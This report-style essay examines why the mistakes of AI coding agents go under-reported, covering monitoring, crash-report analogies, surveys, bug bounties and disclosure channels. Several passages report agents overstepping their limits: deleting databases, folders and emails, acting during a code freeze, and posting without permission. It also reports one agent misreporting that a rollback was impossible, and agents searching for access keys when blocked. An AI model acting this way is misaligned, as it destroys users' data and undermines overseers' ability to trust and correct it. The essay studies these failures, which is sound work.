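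The dispute over Anthropic's most capable models shows how much permission matters to customers. From 9 June 2026, the company required 30 days of data retention for these models, even for customers who had zero data retention. Its reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and every access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

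Many regulated companies still found the models hard to use. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a different design that lets customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts with their own encryption keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen login details, and send alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that the customer then has to find staff to handle them. An early version followed in November. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the data behind it. In the meantime, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can get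 zero data retention on some of these models for a limited time.

OpenAI has previewed a similar system. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention examine each interaction separately. The new ones are meant to find patterns across interactions while showing OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI says the targets include misuse and agents that keep acting after the user has told them to stop, the kind of failure programmers complain about. OpenAI could use these alerts to see that such failures are becoming more common. To find out why, its staff would need the sessions themselves, which customers would have to choose to share.

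The lack of attention may be the easiest of these gaps to narrow, because software can read far more sessions than people can. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, that it has added "misalignment monitoring" whenever the model uses tools in external deployment. This monitoring covers the model's own conduct, so it is closer to a search for agent failures than a filter for criminals is. OpenAI accepts that it takes significant computing power.

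Such a monitor could still fail to flag the folder's deletion. The programmer had asked for a deletion, the name "exports" was ambiguous, and a monitor that reads the transcript has no more information about the folder's contents than the agent had. It might detect that the agent never looked inside the folder, which would be useful to know, but many careless deletions do no harm, and the monitor could not distinguish those from the harmful ones.

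### Why a mistaken deletion is unlike a crash

Software makers faced a similar problem with programs that crashed on computers they could not inspect. Microsoft's answer was Windows Error Reporting, in use since 1999. By 2009, when Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, in *Debugging in the (Very) Large*, described its first ten years, about a billion computers ran its reporting software. It worked like this:

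1. Windows detected a fault, for example a program that stopped on an error it could not handle or that failed to respond to the user for five seconds.
2. The computer asked the user for permission to report it. The preset answer was no, though users could settle the matter once for all future reports.
3. The computer created a label from the program's name, its version and the exact place in the code where it had failed. Microsoft collected reports that probably came from the same bug in one "bucket".
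4. In over 90% of cases the exchange ended there, because Microsoft already had enough data about that error. Otherwise the computer sent more, usually a small extract of its memory.
5. If programmers still could not find the cause, they could request particular files or a full copy of the program's memory from the next computers with the same fault.

Microsoft could therefore count every report and study only a few in depth. By default, the system tried to collect three memory extracts per bucket every 30 days. Glerum and colleagues found that programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported by the system as one reported by a person. They explained that the automatic report recorded the program's internal state, while people described symptoms. Microsoft could also use the pooled data to find faults in other companies' software. In one series of crashes, 96% of the affected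 computers ran a device driver from the same outside firm, a far higher share than among computers in general. Microsoft contacted the firm, which found the bug in its own code.

The whole procedure depends on the first step. Glerum and colleagues define an error as an event in which a program doesn't behave as its programmer intended, and by a similar standard the deletion of the reports was an error. But Windows could not detect what anyone intended, so it reacted to crashes, freezes and failed installations, which an operating system can detect. The command that deleted the folder worked as designed. Claude Code's own error logging could record a crash of the harness, but the harness also worked correctly.

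Programmers could extend Microsoft's system by adding checks to their own software that sent a report whenever a condition that should always hold did not. Harness makers could write such checks for agents. A rule that reports any deletion outside the project would have caught the Cursor agent that deleted a user's Documents folder, but it would have missed the deletion of "exports", which was inside the project. A rule that reports each use of "undo" after an agent's change would record many real mistakes, but also cases where the user just had a better idea, and it would miss any mistakes the user never noticed.

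Agent failures are also harder to group than crashes. A crash tends to recur at the same place in the code, but an agent can delete a folder with a terminal command, a short program or a request to a cloud service. The same command can also be right in one project and harmful in another. Rao and colleagues note that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. Microsoft could wait for a fault to recur and then ask for more evidence, but agent developers cannot count on seeing a similar failure again. If they do not keep the first transcript, they may lose their chance to study the failure.

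### Studying transcripts without reading them

Language models offer another way of grouping events, because they can sort descriptions by meaning. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study conversations with its chatbot in this way, publishing patterns across many users while keeping individual conversations out of view. Its 2026 study of agents applies the same idea to 998,481 tool calls, a random sample from its API. A tool call is a single action that the model requests, such as running a command or sending an email. The analysis has four steps:

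1. Claude reads a tool call together with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation up to that point. It rates the action's risk and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and judges whether the action can be reversed and whether a person appears to be involved.
2. The system groups similar actions into clusters, such as "deploy bug fixes and patches to production web applications".
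3. It calculates the average scores for each cluster and drops clusters with too few calls or too few customers, so that no single customer's work stands out.
4. The researchers study the clusters and the totals. Privacy rules prevent them from opening the underlying records to check a surprising result.

Anthropic found that 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. About 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none. Among the published examples, the cluster with the highest risk score, 6.0, involved hidden ways of stealing access keys. The researchers believe that many such actions were security tests, but they could not distinguish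 real actions from simulated ones.

These results are useful for describing what agents attempt, but they do not give a rate of failure. The study's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and presumably somebody wanted to send most such emails. Reversibility can also depend on facts outside the record. Whether the programmer can recover "exports" depends on whether a backup exists, which Claude would have to guess from the conversation.

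Averages can hide rare mistakes as well. Suppose that a cluster contains 10,000 deletions of old test files. Claude gives 9,990 of them a risk score of 2 and recognises the other ten as serious mistakes, with a score of 9. The average for the cluster is then

(9,990 × 2 + 10 × 9) / 10,000 = 2.007

and a researcher who sees a table of averages sees nothing unusual. If the system put the ten mistakes in a cluster of their own, it might drop the cluster for being too small. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". The trade-off is not absolute, since Anthropic could instruct Claude to count suspected mistakes directly and publish only the total. But Claude would have to recognise them first, from a record that ends when the agent acts.

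What happens after a request is often better evidence of a failure than the request itself. Anthropic can link requests into whole sessions in Claude Code, its own harness, and it used this to study when people interrupt the agent. New users did so in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions are a sign that something may be wrong, even when nobody files a report.

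However, interruptions depend on someone noticing the problem, as do the objections that Tang and colleagues counted, and users watch individual steps less as they gain experience. Newer users let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic argues that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, and their higher rate of interruptions supports this. They still will not interrupt an agent over a problem they have not noticed, such as a missing folder.

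An analyst could also search for later signs of damage. For example, a programmer might return after a week and ask the agent where the reports went. If the company has kept both sessions and can connect them, a language model could match the question to the earlier deletion. This might find failures that no one thought to report, but it would work best for consumer accounts and badly or not at all under the other arrangements. It would also require companies to keep and link more records of what their users do.

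### The privacy objection to wider collection

Many users have good reason to refuse that. A coding session can contain unpublished source code, passwords and the personal data of people who have never heard of the agent. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript, the software removes access keys and tokens in known formats and uploads the rest unchanged. Removing names would not solve the problem either. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, timestamps and details of an agent's activities could allow an outsider to identify its user. If a bank or law firm let another company store such material, it would need new contracts and would have to notify clients, and the data could leak from one more place.

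Compulsory retention could also defeat its own purpose by driving customers away. Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular and could harm its business if competitors did not follow, and within months it was offering alternatives. Customers who dislike a provider's terms can switch to one that keeps no data, or run a model on their own machines. The companies most likely to leave are those with the most sensitive systems, where a mistaken deletion can do great damage.

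Crash reports suggest that a software maker can learn a lot from much less than a transcript. Most of Microsoft's reports consisted of a label, and large organisations could send theirs to a private server and pass on only what they chose. Microsoft still received plenty of data when it asked for consent. The opt-in rate almost doubled after Windows Vista let users agree once to all future reports. Microsoft estimated that users submitted 70% to 80% of error reports on Vista, compared with 40% to 50% of a narrower range on Windows XP. Reporting may work less well for agents, because a crash is easy to notice and a label reveals far less about the user than a transcript does.

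A harness could send the agent's developer a short record of a suspected failure: the versions of the model and the harness, the type of operation, whether the user had approved it, and whether they reversed it. The record need not include code or file names. Developers could then compare versions and notice a sudden rise in reversed deletions. The customer would keep the transcript and could release it if the developer asked about a particular case. The storage that Anthropic and OpenAI are developing for business customers would suit this arrangement, although both companies have designed it mainly to catch misuse.

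The privacy objection is therefore strong against a general duty to hand over transcripts, but much weaker against short records that users agree to send. Anthropic or Cursor could learn from short records that users keep reversing deletions, but someone would have to read sessions to find out why the agent makes those deletions. Even a company that kept every session would have to learn from the programmer that "exports" held the only copy of the reports, because this session does not show it.

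## Why those harmed seldom report

To report the loss to Anthropic, the programmer who lost the "exports" folder, with the only copy of a customer's reports, would have to find the transcript before Claude Code deletes it, identify the command that did the damage, and remove the customer's data from whatever they send. They would also have to admit that they had no backup, and perhaps that they had switched off the confirmation prompt that would have let them stop the command. They could expect little direct help in return, because Anthropic can't restore the reports.

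Most of the benefit would go to other people. Suppose that writing the report takes an hour and has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to a fix. Over the next year the fix would save 500 other users a day's work each (eight hours), while the programmer has a 1 in 20 chance of losing another day to the same fault. With these invented numbers, the expected savings are

others: 1/50 × 500 × 8 = 80 hours

programmer: 1/50 × 1/20 × 8 = 0.008 hours, or about 29 seconds

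The hour it takes to report the failure is very well spent for users as a whole, but the programmer gains too little from reporting to justify even a minute on a simpler form. People who do report therefore presumably want something besides the fix, such as their data back or a refund, or care enough about warning others to give up the time.

What a programmer risks by reporting also depends on who receives the report. A private message to the vendor may expose source code, but future clients won't learn about the missing backup. The programmer can leave the code out of a public post, but the post would still be embarrassing.

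### A developer working alone

A developer who works alone has no employer to fear, so the main obstacles to reporting are probably lack of time and low expectations of what a report would achieve. The developer can restore a deleted file in minutes if git still has it, and a complaint won't bring back a file that is gone. The reply may also blame the user. The advice on Cursor's forum to switch off automatic running, for example, could easily sound like blame to someone who had just lost a Documents folder.

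Individuals have some reason to expect little response from companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging public responses from the companies involved in 2023. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. The paper also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations get more substantive responses than individual users, for instance a formal investigation rather than a blog post. These figures suggest that even public complaints often go unanswered, but they don't show how a vendor treats an ordinary support request, because the database covers all kinds of AI and relies on press reports.

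### An employee who could keep it quiet

If the programmer has an employer, they can also decide whether their manager finds out. They might rebuild the reports over a weekend, or say that a script went wrong, which is true but leaves out the agent.

Some employees are afraid to speak up. *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), by Writer, a company that sells AI software to large businesses, describes a survey of 1,200 executives and 1,200 non-technical employees who use AI at work. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally because they feared retaliation. Among the executives, 90% believed that employees were comfortable raising such concerns. The sample left out programmers, and the question covered bias and ethics as well as accidents, so the 30% may not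 hold for coding agents. The gap still matters, because an executive who believes that everyone speaks up has little reason to look for unreported failures.

Reporting a failure can also expose the reporter's own misconduct. In the same survey, 16% of employees said they used AI systems that their employer had banned, and more than a third had uploaded confidential information to public AI tools. When a banned agent damages a database, an employee can't fully explain the damage without admitting they broke the rule.

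Even where an employer allows AI, workers who blame it for a failure have to admit that it did the work. WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use workplace applications, commissioned a survey of 2,037 working adults in the United States. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (2026) reports that 32.5% admitted to passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. This motive for silence may be weakening as AI use becomes ordinary, but it has not disappeared.

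Others may not know whom to tell. TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea* reports on a survey of British workplaces by ISACA, a professional association that sells training and certification in IT governance, in which 20% of workers were unsure who was responsible for AI failures. BSI, a standards body that sells guidance and certification for managing AI, commissioned a survey of 1,287 business leaders in nine countries. According to Mynavi News' *BSI、日本企業の74%が過去1年にAIの不具合を経験したとする調査レポートを公開* (2026), 75% of their companies had experienced an AI failure in the past year, but only 47% had a process for managing AI incidents.

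Bad news about AI does travel upwards in large organisations. IBM, which sells AI systems and software for governing them, commissioned a survey of 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Gulf. Four in five said that an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the previous year (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). But a company counts towards that figure as soon as one incident reaches the top, even if a hundred smaller ones were never reported by the people who caused them.

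Senior staff also withhold information about breaches. VikingCloud, which sells cybersecurity services, surveyed security leaders about breaches of all kinds, not only those involving AI. According to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Breaches Go Unreported as AI-Driven Threats Surge, 2025 Report Finds*, 48% had withheld information about a breach and 22% had concealed five or more. The main reasons they gave were fear of punishment by the board and concern about reputational or financial consequences.

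### A company with customers and investors

When a failure does reach management, the company still decides whether to tell the vendor or anyone else. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect concern about reputation to keep such failures out of public view. They think this hides the cases that would be most useful for governance: the subtle and unexpected failures that companies regularly discover internally. They consulted industry practitioners but did not measure how often companies stay silent, so their claim is a judgement.

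At Meta, for example, an employee used an AI agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on that answer exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest internal severity rating. The public learned of it because The Information, a news site, reported it. Meta then confirmed the incident but said that no user data was mishandled.

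A company may stay silent for legal reasons as well as to protect its reputation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that legal requirements make it risky to store and share complete incident data. Even a manager who wants to help the vendor may therefore need a lawyer's approval before sending a transcript, and the lawyer is safer refusing.

Companies admit far more in anonymous surveys than they publish. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 31% of them, at roughly 210 companies, had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. For *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), Kumar, HN and colleagues searched incident databases, security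 advisories, press reports and other public sources from 2022 to September 2026 and found 92 failures that involved no attacker.

This comparison is rough because a policy violation can be trivial, some of the 210 cases may have involved an attacker, and the registry is not presented as complete. Dataiku also benefits when companies worry about their agents. But if companies routinely published their agents' accidents, a worldwide search covering more than four years should have found more of them than one poll of 685 executives did.

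Another poll suggests that many of these events have consequences. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, nearly two thirds reported incidents related to agents in the past year. According to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 61% of the affected organisations had data exposed and 43% had their operations disrupted. Token Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the control of agents, paid for the survey.

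The best evidence would come from asking companies whether an agent had harmed them and whom they had told. A survey by HiddenLayer (2026), which sells protection for AI systems, comes close. Of its 250 IT and security leaders, 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. The survey also found that 31% did not know whether their organisation had suffered an AI security breach in the past year. However, it covers only security breaches, and agents were involved in just one in eight of the AI breaches reported. The 53% is also a share of respondents, not of breaches, and some of them may have hidden one breach and reported ten. The figure shows that many security leaders are willing to stay silent, but it is weak evidence of the share of agent failures that they hide.

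### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must by law describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, including those of AI. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested how well these descriptions match what goes wrong. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the event.

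Language models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as security vulnerabilities or false information. The researchers then checked whether each company had disclosed the same type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing. The models' labels agreed well with a human coder's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

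| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The study counts Meta's January 2026 warning to investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as disclosing a security risk, so a company can appear in the top row without ever having told investors that something went wrong. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

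General warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had never warned about fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For malfunctions, errors and attacks, the categories closest to agent failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. But companies that only deployed a system, as most businesses using someone else's agent do, had given advance warning in 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that provided one.

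The study behind these figures measures what companies tell investors about incidents that were already public, usually through the press, so the figures aren't a rate of concealment. It omits any deletion that nobody outside the company noticed. A missing disclosure also doesn't imply that a company broke the law, since a large firm can lose a database without its investors having any reason to care. The study doesn't cover private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It does show that even a legal duty to inform investors produces mostly general warnings, from which someone trying to prevent a repeat would learn very little.

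### Under-reporting in medicine and at work

The surveys on AI only suggest that harm goes unreported, but other fields have measured how much does. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of harmful drug reactions reported to official schemes with the number researchers found by more intensive methods. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

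Hospitals also miss much of the harm that occurs on their own wards. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Reviewers searched the patients' medical records for harm caused by their care, and inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained each event. All the hospitals had such a system, but staff had reported only an estimated 14% of the events.

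The administrators gave two explanations for the 86% of events that went unreported. For 61% of all events, they said that staff had not regarded what happened as something to report. For the other 25%, staff usually reported such events but had not done so this time. Fear and embarrassment may have contributed, but the main reason was that staff did not think they had anything to report. The same is likely true of programmers, many of whom consider it normal for an agent to break an instruction or delete a file.

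Rosenman and colleagues (2006) compared several sets of records on workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan, including workers' compensation claims. They concluded that the national statistics, which relied on a survey of employers, missed 61% of the known cases, and up to 68% once they allowed for cases missing from every source. Part of that gap was deliberate, since the survey did not cover groups such as the self-employed.

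Several of the conditions behind these numbers also apply to agents. Reporting takes time and benefits strangers, the cause is often uncertain, and the person reporting may be blamed. Unlike doctors and nurses, a developer who loses a folder may have no professional training in reporting and no established place to send a report. Harmed users also often chose the agent's settings themselves, so complaining about the agent invites questions about those choices.

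Other conditions make agent failures more likely to be reported than medical errors. Programmers may be angry enough to complain because they have lost their own work, whereas doctors usually report harm done to someone else. Software can also do most of the reporting, as it did with Windows crashes, so faults that a computer can recognise need not go unreported so often.

The medical percentages also depend on an independent count of the harm, usually from patients' records. Nobody has a comparable count for agents, so the finding that 94% of drug reactions go unreported is no basis for assuming the same of agent failures. The older fields do show that most harm can go unreported even when it is physical and the reporting scheme is well established.

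### Those who do speak up

Some of those harmed do report what happened. Cursor's forum contains complaints about single deleted files, and PocketOS's founder publicly described the loss of his database the day after it happened. Reid and colleagues mention two other cases that became known through posts on X: a Replit agent deleted a live database, and an agent built with the open-source tool OpenClaw deleted the emails of Meta's alignment director while she watched.

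Going public makes sense for some people. PocketOS needed copies of its data that only Railway had, and publicity gave the founder leverage over Railway. A public post can also bring sympathy and technical advice, but it works better for someone with an audience or an unusual story. An unknown developer who loses a local folder has no comparable audience and often no vendor with a copy to return.

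Security researchers have the clearest incentive to publish, because discoveries build their reputation. In the registry that Kumar and colleagues compiled, 285 of 487 records come from researchers' demonstrations or from vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors, and only five of those involved actual harm. One security blog, Embrace the Red, accounts for at least 75 records, nearly as many as all the failures that involved no attacker. Many of the registry's records are therefore evidence of what an agent could do under attack, and readers can learn little from them about what goes wrong in ordinary work.

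Companies that do go public tend to do so late and leave out details. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI, compiled 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

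A company also has less to lose by reporting a failure when the damage is already visible. PocketOS's customers could not see their reservations, so they would have known something was wrong even if the founder had written nothing. A company that restores its database overnight, before any customer tries to log in, can still keep the failure secret. It may have suffered the same failure for the same reasons, but it has more to lose and less to gain from a public post.

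## Voluntary channels to vendors and public databases

A user who wants to report an agent's failure has several places to send it, but most exist mainly for other purposes. Feedback commands help a company improve its product, issue trackers collect software bugs, bounties attract security researchers, and incident databases gather news. Reporting through these channels is voluntary, unlike the reporting that some laws require of AI companies. Each channel has its own rules about who may use it and what evidence they must provide.

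### Feedback commands and customer support

The quickest way to report a failure to the vendor is from inside the tool. A Claude Code user can type "/feedback" to send Anthropic a copy of the whole conversation, including code. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the company keeps this copy for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products. The user can also open a public report on GitHub at the same time.

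This would suit the programmer who lost the "exports" folder, who would only have to add that the folder held the only copy of the reports. But the command also sends the rest of the conversation, some of which may belong to the customer.

Anthropic treats transcripts differently when users share them after a satisfaction survey, keeping them for up to six months and not training models on them. The survey is badly timed for catching unobserved failures, because it asks how the session is going when the user may not know that anything is missing.

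Employees may not have Claude Code's feedback command. Their company can disable it, and it is off by default when Claude Code runs through a third-party cloud. Where the command is available, Anthropic explains in its documentation what happens to the data but does not promise a reply.

Customer support is more useful to someone who wants their data back. A cloud host may be able to restore a copy, as Railway did for PocketOS, and a software company can refund a subscription. But support staff deal with one customer's problem at a time, and they can close a request once the customer has the data back, even if nobody has asked why the agent deleted it.

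Users' reports go to the company that supplies the agent, which may not be the company that made the model. A programmer who uses JetBrains' agent Junie with a Claude model would naturally write to JetBrains. If the fault lies in the model's behaviour, Anthropic won't hear of it unless someone at JetBrains recognises this and passes the report on.

### Public issue trackers

Several coding agents have a public issue tracker on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem. Other users can read the report, add their own experience or suggest a workaround, so it can help people even if the vendor never answers. The project's maintainers can label the report, ask for details and close it.

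*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) counts 14,804 issues on these trackers for Claude Code, 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex. It is much less clear how many of them describe lost data. A blog post, *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days* (2026), found three reports, filed between 25 April and 8 May 2026, of Claude Code running git commands that destroyed uncommitted work. The reporters used different operating systems and versions, so the cause is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one computer.

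Three reports in two weeks would come to about 80 a year, but this is a weak basis for any total because the post covers one tool and one way of losing work, and includes only the reports its author happened to find. Someone would have to read the reports to count them properly, because users may describe the same loss as a deleted folder, an overwritten file or an "undo" button that failed.

The best figures on how vendors respond come from a study of a different kind of problem. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) examined reports about how well people can see and read what the tools display:

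| Tool | Reports closed | Closed reports marked "completed" | Reports in which a maintainer took part | Median time until a person closed it | Median time until a bot closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 87% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 0.3 days | 29.4 days |
| GitHub Copilot | About 87% | 66.0% | 66.4% | 4.6 days | 62.2 days |
| OpenCode | 84.2% | 58.3% | 19.3% | 3.7 days | 77.7 days |
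| Codex | 33.8% | 66.7% | 2.8% | 24.8 days | No bot closures |

Automated accounts closed 73.8% of all Claude Code reports, so users can infer little about their chance of a fix from a high closure rate. About 10% of all Claude Code reports were closed and marked as completed (0.87 × 0.113), compared with about 23% for Codex (0.338 × 0.667), although Codex closed a much smaller share of its reports. Times to closure by a person also need careful interpretation, because "a person" can be anyone without a bot account, including the user who filed the report.

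Vendors may treat lost files as more urgent than an unreadable display, so the percentages may not apply to reports of data loss. Staff may also read reports without commenting. Still, a user who files a report on Claude Code's tracker cannot count on an answer from a maintainer.

Closing duplicate reports can be sensible, as grouping crash reports was for Microsoft, if someone still counts each duplicate and reads its details. If nobody does, the second user's version number and exact command remain unread in a closed report that looks resolved.

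Closing inactive reports further obscures failures. A programmer who has rebuilt a lost folder has no reason to keep commenting, and if nobody else has the same problem that month, the report becomes inactive and is closed even though the fault is still there.

Large software projects used this method before coding agents existed. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that maintainers and bots for Microsoft's code editor VS Code closed 5,951 issues in December 2025 to clear out old reports. Among the coding agents in the study, Gemini CLI had closed 81.8% of its issues, with a median resolution time of 10.84 days, and its backlog settled at around 1,800 issues. OpenCode's median was 0.82 days, but it closed a smaller share, and the study suggests that OpenCode's maintainers fix the easiest problems quickly and defer the rest. A one-time deletion that nobody can reproduce is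 unlikely to be an easy problem.

Automatic closing can also mislead researchers. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* uses only closed bug reports, so that each would include enough discussion or some confirmation of a defect. The study kept 3,864 of 6,051 reports after checking them by hand and removing duplicates. The manual check matters because a bot can close a report that nobody has confirmed. The sample also excludes reports that stay open.

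### Whether a bounty covers an unprompted deletion

A bug bounty pays people outside a company to report flaws in its products. Specialists read the reports, and the rules often promise an acknowledgement, so a bounty is attractive to anyone whose forum post has been ignored. Anthropic lists its bounties and a form for security vulnerabilities among the ways it hears from third parties. But an agent that destroys something without being asked to has often not been hacked, so the failure may not count as a security vulnerability.

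| Programme | Would it accept an agent's unprompted deletion? | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security bounty | Probably only if the harness failed to enforce a permission | A working demonstration that others can repeat |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | No | A general method of getting past the model's safeguards on biological threats |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Possibly | "Plausible and material harm" |
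| Google's AI bounty | Apparently not | An attack, for example one that alters a victim's data |

In its security bounty rules of 7 May 2026, Anthropic excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including hallucinations (statements the model makes up). The rules don't specifically mention destructive commands, but a model's mistaken assumption that a folder contains test output seems closer to this exclusion than to a security hole. If Claude Code should have asked the programmer before running the command and didn't, however, that would be a flaw in the harness. Anthropic welcomes reports of ways around the permission prompt, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates because it is already working on a broader fix.

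Whether the programme covers the deletion can therefore depend on a setting. If the programmer had told Claude Code to accept edits automatically, the rules make the programmer responsible for what it changes in the working folder. Anthropic gives an e-mail address for reporting safety problems with the model itself and asks for enough detail to replicate the issue. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but makes no such promise for reports sent to that address.

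Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to break its rules across a wide range of requests. It is not a general channel for reporting dangerous agents. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic judges each jailbreak by whether it extracts answers to a set of harmful questions about biology.

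OpenAI has the least restrictive rules. The programme that OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March covers problems that are not security vulnerabilities, and one category covers any potentially harmful action by an OpenAI agent that the other categories do not. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Codex, the company's coding agent, among the products that researchers can test. If an agent deleted a folder with a customer's only reports, that could count as material harm, but OpenAI decides case by case.

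Payment is less likely. SecurityWeek reports that the highest reward, $7,500, is for submissions that describe a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clearly recommend how to fix it. OpenAI also requires hijacking attacks, in which an outsider's text takes control of the agent, to work at least half the time, but it does not apply that threshold to the broader category.

It is reasonable to require that a reported attack be reproducible, because an attacker needs a method that works, but the requirement suits accidents badly. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder in one of every 1,000 clean-ups. A reviewer who repeats the task ten times has about a 1% chance of seeing the mistake and may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to fix, even though the agent would delete about 1,000 wrong folders across a million clean-ups.

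Google separates attacks from accidents most clearly. Its bug bounty programme, announced in October 2025, pays researchers up to $20,000 for an attack that modifies a victim's data in one of its main products, and up to $15,000 in a second group of products that includes its coding agent Jules. But according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, alignment issues, in which a model does something other than what its developer or user intended, are out of scope. A report of a file lost through an agent's mistake would therefore not qualify for a bounty, though a report of an attack that caused the same loss could. Google asks people to report alignment issues through the feedback function in each product, with the model's name and the context.

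### The proposal for shared flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) addresses several of these gaps with three proposals modelled on computer security, where researchers have long had established ways to report software vulnerabilities to companies. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws in AI systems. Companies would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith. A coordinating body would send each report to every party that might have the same problem.

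For agents, the coordinating body would matter most. If a Claude model tends to search for access keys when something blocks it, the problem may appear in Claude Code, Cursor and Junie. A Cursor user has no easy way to tell the other companies, and may not know which of them can fix the cause. A shared form would also make it easier to see that users of three different tools had reported the same fault.

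Individual companies have now made part of the second change. OpenAI accepts reports of harmful behaviour that isn't a security vulnerability, and Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. But the companies' programmes differ widely in scope, and each report still goes first to a single vendor. Under its security rules, Anthropic may share a report with third parties where needed but doesn't have to, and it asks the researcher to tell nobody else until it confirms in writing. Participants in the biology scheme need Anthropic's consent to disclose even a flaw it has fixed. Secrecy makes good sense for biological threats, but for an agent that deletes folders it would delay a warning that other users could act on immediately.

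The proposal is also aimed more at researchers than at people who have just lost their work. A researcher can take an afternoon to reproduce a fault and fill in a form, but an ordinary user may have only a transcript and the knowledge that a folder is missing.

### The public post and the Replit deletion

A complaint on social media can also reach a vendor, sometimes faster than one sent through official channels. The best-known case is the Replit deletion of July 2025. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was posting on X about building an app with Replit's agent when he reported that it had wiped his live database during a freeze on changes he had ordered. He posted screenshots in which the agent said it had ignored his instructions. The agent had also told him that he could not roll the database back, but he later reported that the rollback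 had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, answered on X within days. He called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an unfinished version of an app would no longer touch real data. Replit was preparing a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code.

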